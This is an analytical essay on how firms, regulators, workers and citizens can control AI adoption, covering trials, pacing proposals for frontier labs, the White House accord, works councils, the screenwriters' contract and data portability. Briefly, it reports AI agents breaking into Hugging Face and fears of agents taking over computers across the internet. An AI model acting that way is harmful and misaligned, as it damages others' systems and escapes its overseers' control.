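*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) explains why a regulator might have to *require* trials. In the paper's model, developers are more optimistic than society about the risks and ignore much of the harm to others, so they release too much too soon. Making them pay for the harm afterwards is not enough, because optimists don't expect to pay much. Charging optimists a higher tax in advance would lead every developer to pretend to be pessimistic. The regulator does better to limit the number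 of users at first, then approve or withdraw the product after seeing the results.

Financial regulators already run limited trials called sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started one in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as evidence that developers sometimes voluntarily limit access so they can learn about risks.

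Their model has no trial stage if release is irreversible, because they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which makes information worthless. In practice, a small irreversible trial can still be useful. If the hospital could never remove the system from the one-tenth of its clinics that tried it, the trial would be worth 0.2 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.8. If the effects can be learned only through use, that is still better than adopting everywhere or waiting.

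For a firm, a pilot can also build skills that waiting cannot. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying a system, piloting it and waiting. Suppose a system costs 12 to install and brings in 10 this year. Next year's technology will bring in 20, but a system installed now will bring in only 12 next year because it captures a fifth of the improvement. Deploying now is worth 10 − 12 + 12 = 10, and waiting to install next year's technology is worth 20 − 12 = 8.

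If next year's technology will bring in 30 instead, deploying now is worth 12 and waiting is worth 18, so faster progress has made it sensible to wait. A pilot that costs 1 and makes the firm 10% better at using AI is worth even more, 33 − 12 − 1 = 20. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, leaves out competition, which could make waiting or piloting less attractive. The argument also hardly applies to a clinic that rents an AI scribe, because the supplier's updates give the clinic most of the improvement anyway.

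### Which facts decide?

Much of Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is about the facts of particular harms. Fisher and Hanemann ask whether use is the only way to learn about an effect, and if so, how much use it takes. For example, an oil company may have to drill to find out how much oil there is, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting the forest down.

For AI, the answer depends on the kind of harm. Laboratories can test whether a model can break into computer systems before releasing it. Researchers can't find out whether doctors lose skill unless some of them use AI, but the Polish and Norwegian studies each got their first evidence from fewer than 20 doctors. Effects on employment or elections may appear only when millions of people use AI, so a small trial could easily miss them.

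Whether to wait also depends on how long a harm takes to appear and how hard adoption is to undo. The reversals so far suggest that changing supplier is often affordable, but they provide much less evidence about giving up AI after years of reliance. A hospital therefore has little reason to delay an AI scribe it can cancel next month. It has more reason to wait, or to run a long trial, before it stops training people to do a job that AI has taken over.

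The case for waiting is strongest when a laboratory considers publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. It can never recall the copies, but before publishing it can learn a lot from its own tests and from customers who use the model on the laboratory's computers. Many of those customers benefit in the meantime, so the delay does less harm than it would if nobody could use the model.

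## What has collective control been argued to require?

A laboratory that delays publishing a dangerous model achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar one the following month. Stopping both takes collective control, in which a group such as an industry, a workforce or a country decides together whether, when or how to adopt a technology. People disagree about which group should have this control, but their arguments name much the same conditions:

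- **Knowledge of effects.** The group knows enough about a system to judge it.
- **An early decision point.** The group decides before much else depends on the system.
- **The power to refuse.** The group can say no and make the refusal stick.
- **Assurance about rivals.** Those who hold back can expect their competitors to hold back too.
- **A way to check.** Outsiders can find out whether each party is keeping its promise.
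- **The means to reverse.** The group can withdraw a system that turns out badly.

Collingridge's dilemma explains why knowledge, timing and reversal matter. Assurance and checking matter because of competition, as in the example of two firms that both adopt AI although neither wants to. Some groups don't face this competition, so they can do without assurance and checking. A city that bans its police from using facial recognition, for example, doesn't risk losing customers to another city, as OpenAI does to Google.

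### A letter from inside the laboratories

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

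In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi points out that the employees asked for preparations to coordinate later and did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Labs lacked assurance that others would slow down too, and a way to check. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

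The US government already had some power to refuse. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. But Washington can't do this to a Chinese laboratory. Holding back a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one, which was the signatories' main worry.

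### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that laboratories should slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He later thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two of study would greatly reduce the risk. His later view implies that it had become possible to learn about AI's effects.

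He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts lasting access much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

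Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would limit adoption by customers but let the laboratories adopt their own models as fast as they liked.

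### Verification

An evaluator who works inside a company can see more than an evaluator who only tests a finished model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. He compares them to the officials bank regulators sometimes place inside large banks. But a bank supervisor works for the state and can use its powers, while a laboratory that invites an evaluator in can restrict what the evaluator sees unless a law forbids it.

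Laboratories seem to have given outside evaluators some access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the evaluators but argues that the laboratories have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. This concern is understandable, since the same evaluators may visit a competitor, but restricting their access also limits how much one laboratory can learn about whether another is holding back.

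It is harder for countries to check on each other. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could probably find the data centre, but they couldn't tell from outside what its chips were computing. A better training method might not require a new data centre. Governments would have to let foreigners inspect some of their most valuable computers, or rely on spies.

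### Competition law and enforcement

Competitors who agree to delay a product risk breaking the law, even if they mean well. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and public safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

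Companies can usually publish safety standards or lobby for a law together, so the July letter was fairly safe legally. An agreement not to train a stronger model until next summer would be much riskier.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some work, and the other developers are told and pause too. The developers analyse the danger and resume once they have adequate safeguards. In the loosest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In stricter versions, developers sign an agreement or share a single auditor, and in the strictest, the law requires them to pause.

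A voluntary pause carries less antitrust risk but gives competitors little assurance. A signed agreement gives them more assurance but creates more legal risk. A government that orders the pause can remove the antitrust problem and punish companies that cheat, but only those in its jurisdiction.

### The White House accord

Two weeks after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to test the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

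The accord covers how carefully a company develops AI but doesn't limit how fast. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The article adds that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. The accord does allow for its measures to become law later.

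Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose an auditor whose future income may depend on pleasing it, and two companies could pass very different tests. Common standards could fix the second problem, and the signatories promised to meet regularly to write them.

The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that January date. This is more than many voluntary agreements achieve in two months, but nobody has yet said what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

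### The US–China dialogue

In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping also agreed on a channel for warning each other's countries about serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

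The channel could give both sides knowledge they would otherwise lack, and neither has to slow its own laboratories to take part. That is probably why they could agree on it. But it gives no assurance that either will hold back.

Amodei's proposal shows why such assurance is hard to get. He wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps advanced chips from it. Chip controls could preserve an American lead and so give American laboratories time to slow down, but China has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi dismissed the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook", and quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling it an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

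### What Anthropic did next

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and outlined a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. The law's five parts, described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, match the conditions fairly well.

| Proposed rule | What it would provide |
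|---|---|
| Risk assessments when a company starts to train a new model or use it internally, as well as at release | Knowledge and an earlier decision point |
| Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model | The power to refuse |
| Embedded evaluators at every leading company | A way to check |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors | Time to learn before deeper reliance |
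| Safety standards that rise with a model's capability, backed by power to stop training or release | Assurance that domestic rivals face the same limits |

The waiting period is the most original part. If a laboratory needs four months to build each new model with the help of the last one, a wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to six or seven months. The actual effect would be smaller, since staff could keep using older models in the meantime and Amodei would exempt safety research. An agency could extend the wait.

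Anthropic has started a 14-day version of this rule on its own. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and may postpone it again. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

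Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google had made no promise to wait, and its releases may have been unrelated to Anthropic. But Anthropic held back without any assurance that Google would do the same. Diario TI notes that Anthropic presents its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, which makes them easier to begin but gives rivals less reason to rely on them.

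### Opposition to a slowdown

Trump rejected the idea in September. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If that is right, a country that pauses while its rival continues may lose something it can never get back. His argument is strongest against a slowdown by one country alone and weaker against one that both countries could verify, because neither would then gain a lead.

Others object to who would be in charge. Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A common speed limit may hurt the leading company less than those trying to catch up. Amodei also says self-regulation is not enough, so the two disagree less about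 the remedy than Karpf's title suggests.

In the Freedom Bunker article, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that large laboratories with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. He also objects that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who could shut a model down.

Some politicians think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban is clearer than a waiting period, but it needs just as much verification and an agreed test of which systems people can't control.

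By early December, the laboratories had given some evaluators access, and one laboratory had delayed a model. Without a law, the laboratories could change their own release dates, their security and what outsiders may inspect, but only governments could make competitors wait.

### German works councils

Workers in Germany have had rights over new technology since long before chatbots. In a workplace with at least five employees, staff can elect a works council to represent them. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this requirement to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Much workplace AI is covered because it records who used it and how.

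If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021, employers have also had to tell the council in good time about plans to use AI, and the council can call in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess an AI system.

These rights meet several of the conditions. The council gets knowledge from the expert, decides before the system is in use, and can go to court if the employer ignores the council. In practice, councils mostly negotiate terms. For example, a council might accept an AI assistant on condition that managers don't use its records to rank staff. The American recruiters whose employers set goals for using AI had nobody to negotiate such terms for them.

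German works councils can't block every use of AI. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used it in a web browser with their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they did, and the court found no monitoring that required the council's consent. A council therefore has less power over informal adoption than over a system the employer installs. When AI leads to large job cuts, a council can negotiate compensation but generally can't prevent the cuts. Fewer than half of German private-sector employees have a works council.

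A council also can't bind its firm's competitors. If its terms make AI less profitable, a competitor without a council may gain an advantage. A union that bargains with a whole industry has less of this problem.

### The screenwriters' agreement

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won such terms in 2023 after a strike of 148 days. Its agreement with the major American studios had four main provisions on AI:

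- AI can't count as a writer, and text it produces doesn't count as source material.
- A studio can't require a writer to use AI.
- A writer may use AI if the studio consents.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.

Under the agreement, the rule on source material keeps writers from losing pay or credit when they rewrite an AI-generated draft. Writers usually earn less for rewriting a script than for creating one, so without the rule a studio might generate a poor first draft with AI and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate.

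Since the major studios all signed, none could undercut the others by ignoring these terms, as long as the guild could detect violations. Detecting them is hard because a script doesn't show who wrote it, and a studio executive could retype an AI's outline and present it as their own. The duty of disclosure helps because a studio that hides the source breaks its contract, and the guild can take the studio to arbitration.

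The writers' 2023 agreement let studios keep adopting AI but changed who decides whether a writer uses it and who gets paid. Studios remained free to use it in budgeting or marketing, and producers outside the agreement didn't have to follow it. The agreement also left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, though the guild reserved the right to argue that they may not. The contract ran only until 1 May 2026, so that question and the terms the writers had already won became matters for the next contract. A union has to keep enough bargaining power to defend such terms every few years, which will be harder if AI makes its members easier to replace.

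### Citizens' assemblies

AI can also affect people who are neither workers nor customers. A citizens' assembly gives some of them a say. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the question over several days or months, and vote on recommendations.

A citizens' assembly can give its members knowledge and time for thought, but its power depends on whether others act on its recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament put the question to a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters agreed. In France, 150 citizens proposed 149 measures on climate change in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but then rejected some, and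 the government weakened many others.

An assembly on AI would probably work best on a question that a public body can settle, such as whether a city's police may use facial recognition or whether a health service may let AI deal with patients on its own. The council or ministry could promise in advance to hold a binding vote on the recommendations. An assembly on how fast OpenAI should train its next model could be just as thoughtful, but nobody would have to consider its recommendations.

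### A thousand Americans write principles for a model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative, to help write a "constitution" for an AI model. A constitution is a list of principles that the model uses to judge and revise its own answers, and Anthropic trains its models partly with one.

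The participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers removed irrelevant or duplicate statements, kept those with broad support across groups of like-minded voters, and rewrote them as principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

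Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two scored about equally on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories. Ordinary people could therefore influence how a model behaves without making it noticeably less capable. Anthropic later added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

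The participants influenced one principle but had no power over Anthropic. The company chose the question, the researchers decided which statements to merge, and the company picked what to keep. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should release a model, to whom, or for what purposes. They also voted on general statements, which are easier to agree on than hard cases. Such an exercise could change more if a laboratory promised beforehand to adopt whatever passed a certain threshold.

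### Portability and exit clauses

A buyer can act alone to protect its ability to leave by putting an exit clause in its contract, as the American budget office now tells federal agencies to do. A good clause states how much notice the buyer must give, how long the supplier will help with the move, what this costs and when the supplier will delete its copy of the data. The best time to ask for one is before signing, when the supplier still wants the sale.

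Many buyers are too small to bargain, so the EU has made some of these terms compulsory. Its Data Act has applied since September 2025 to cloud services, including most software that a supplier runs for its customers online. Many hosted AI services probably fall under it. The main rules are:

- A customer can start the process of leaving with no more than two months' notice.
- The supplier must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days isn't technically feasible.
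- The customer can retrieve its data for at least another 30 days.
- Suppliers can charge no more than their costs for switching, and from 12 January 2027 they can charge nothing.

A supplier may still charge a customer for ending a fixed-term contract early, and it doesn't have to hand over its trade secrets. A clinic could take its notes and templates to another scribe, but probably not a model fine-tuned on the old supplier's platform.

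Consumers have a similar right under the EU's data protection law, which lets them obtain the personal data they have provided in a form that other software can read. A person could use this right to move three years of conversations to a new chatbot. The right generally doesn't extend to what the old chatbot has inferred about them, though a new one could infer much of it again from the conversations.

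All these rules deal with supplier lock-in and do nothing to reduce reliance on AI. A hospital that wants to be able to work without AI has to have its own staff regularly practise doing so, which no supplier can promise in a contract.

### Power and Progress

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make the most ambitious case for collective control in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that whether new technology makes most people better off depends on what kind of technology people build and who has the power to claim the gains.

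Their examples cover a thousand years. Better mills and ploughs raised output in medieval Europe, but lords and the Church took most of the benefit. When a dean in Suffolk built his own windmill in 1191, the local abbot, whose mills would have lost business, had it pulled down. Early factories in Britain made their owners rich while real wages barely rose for decades. Workers began to receive a larger share in the second half of the nineteenth century, as new industries needed more of them and as unions and a wider right to vote gave them influence.

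Acemoglu and Johnson call this influence countervailing power, the power of organised groups to oppose those who control a technology. For AI, they want stronger worker organisations and civil society groups, along with policies such as lower taxes on labour, subsidies for technology that helps workers, and the break-up of the largest technology companies. Their model is the environmental movement, which first changed what people thought was acceptable, then organised, and eventually won subsidies and rules that moved research towards renewable energy.

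This history supports the claim that the power to refuse matters more than good advice. The screenwriters had no better knowledge of AI than the studios, but they could stop work. The history is less helpful for deciding what organised groups should ask for. British wages rose for several reasons, so it's hard to say how much the unions contributed. A powerful group may also protect its own members at everyone else's expense, as the abbot did. A doctors' association could oppose AI that makes care cheaper, and patients might find it hard to tell whether the association was defending them or its members' incomes.

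### The case for leaving decisions dispersed

Friedrich Hayek's essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) contains the classic argument against central decisions. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances and is scattered among millions of people who could never report all of it to a planner. For example, a nurse knows which part of a form wastes her time, and a small firm knows which of its customers hate talking to a machine. Kim and colleagues found the same problem among administrators who evaluated AI for health systems.

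Dispersed choice also produces experiments. If every hospital decides for itself, some will adopt a bad system and others will avoid it, and all of them can compare the results. If a national committee picked one AI scribe for everyone and chose badly, every hospital would have the bad system and none could compare it with another. Rules can also become outdated. An article in Lawfare argues that many American proposals treat AI as a static, uniform technology, so their definitions may not fit later models.

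Companies can also gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a few large companies care far more about each rule than millions of consumers do. Le Pogam makes a version of this argument against Amodei's plan. Amodei's answer is to exempt companies that aren't at the frontier. That protects small firms from paperwork, but a growing company would still face the full burden just as it became a serious competitor.

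These are good reasons to let a clinic choose its own AI scribe, but they are weaker where a choice harms people who had no part in it. A company that publishes a model able to break into computers may know its own circumstances perfectly, but most of the victims will be outside the company. Dispersed choice also can't solve problems in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. And the choices are only partly dispersed, since a handful of laboratories decide what hospitals and small firms can buy.

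### Resilience

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly to new technology. They oppose policies that limit who may have powerful models. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure or abuse of power could affect everyone.

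They prefer resilience, which is society's ability to limit damage when something goes wrong and recover from it. Measures to build it include better cybersecurity, incident reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, and technical experts in government. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them.

A country can start on most of this without assurance that its rivals will do the same, and it benefits from doing so whether AI develops quickly or slowly. But a pause that needs China's consent may never begin.

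The events of 2026 give their argument mixed support. Adoption by American firms has indeed been gradual, but a model can do harm without wide adoption, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Resilience also takes time to build. A hospital may need months to repair its old software, while a laboratory can at any time release a model that finds the flaws. Restricting such a model for those months, as OpenAI tried to do with Astra, gives the hospital a chance to finish the repairs.
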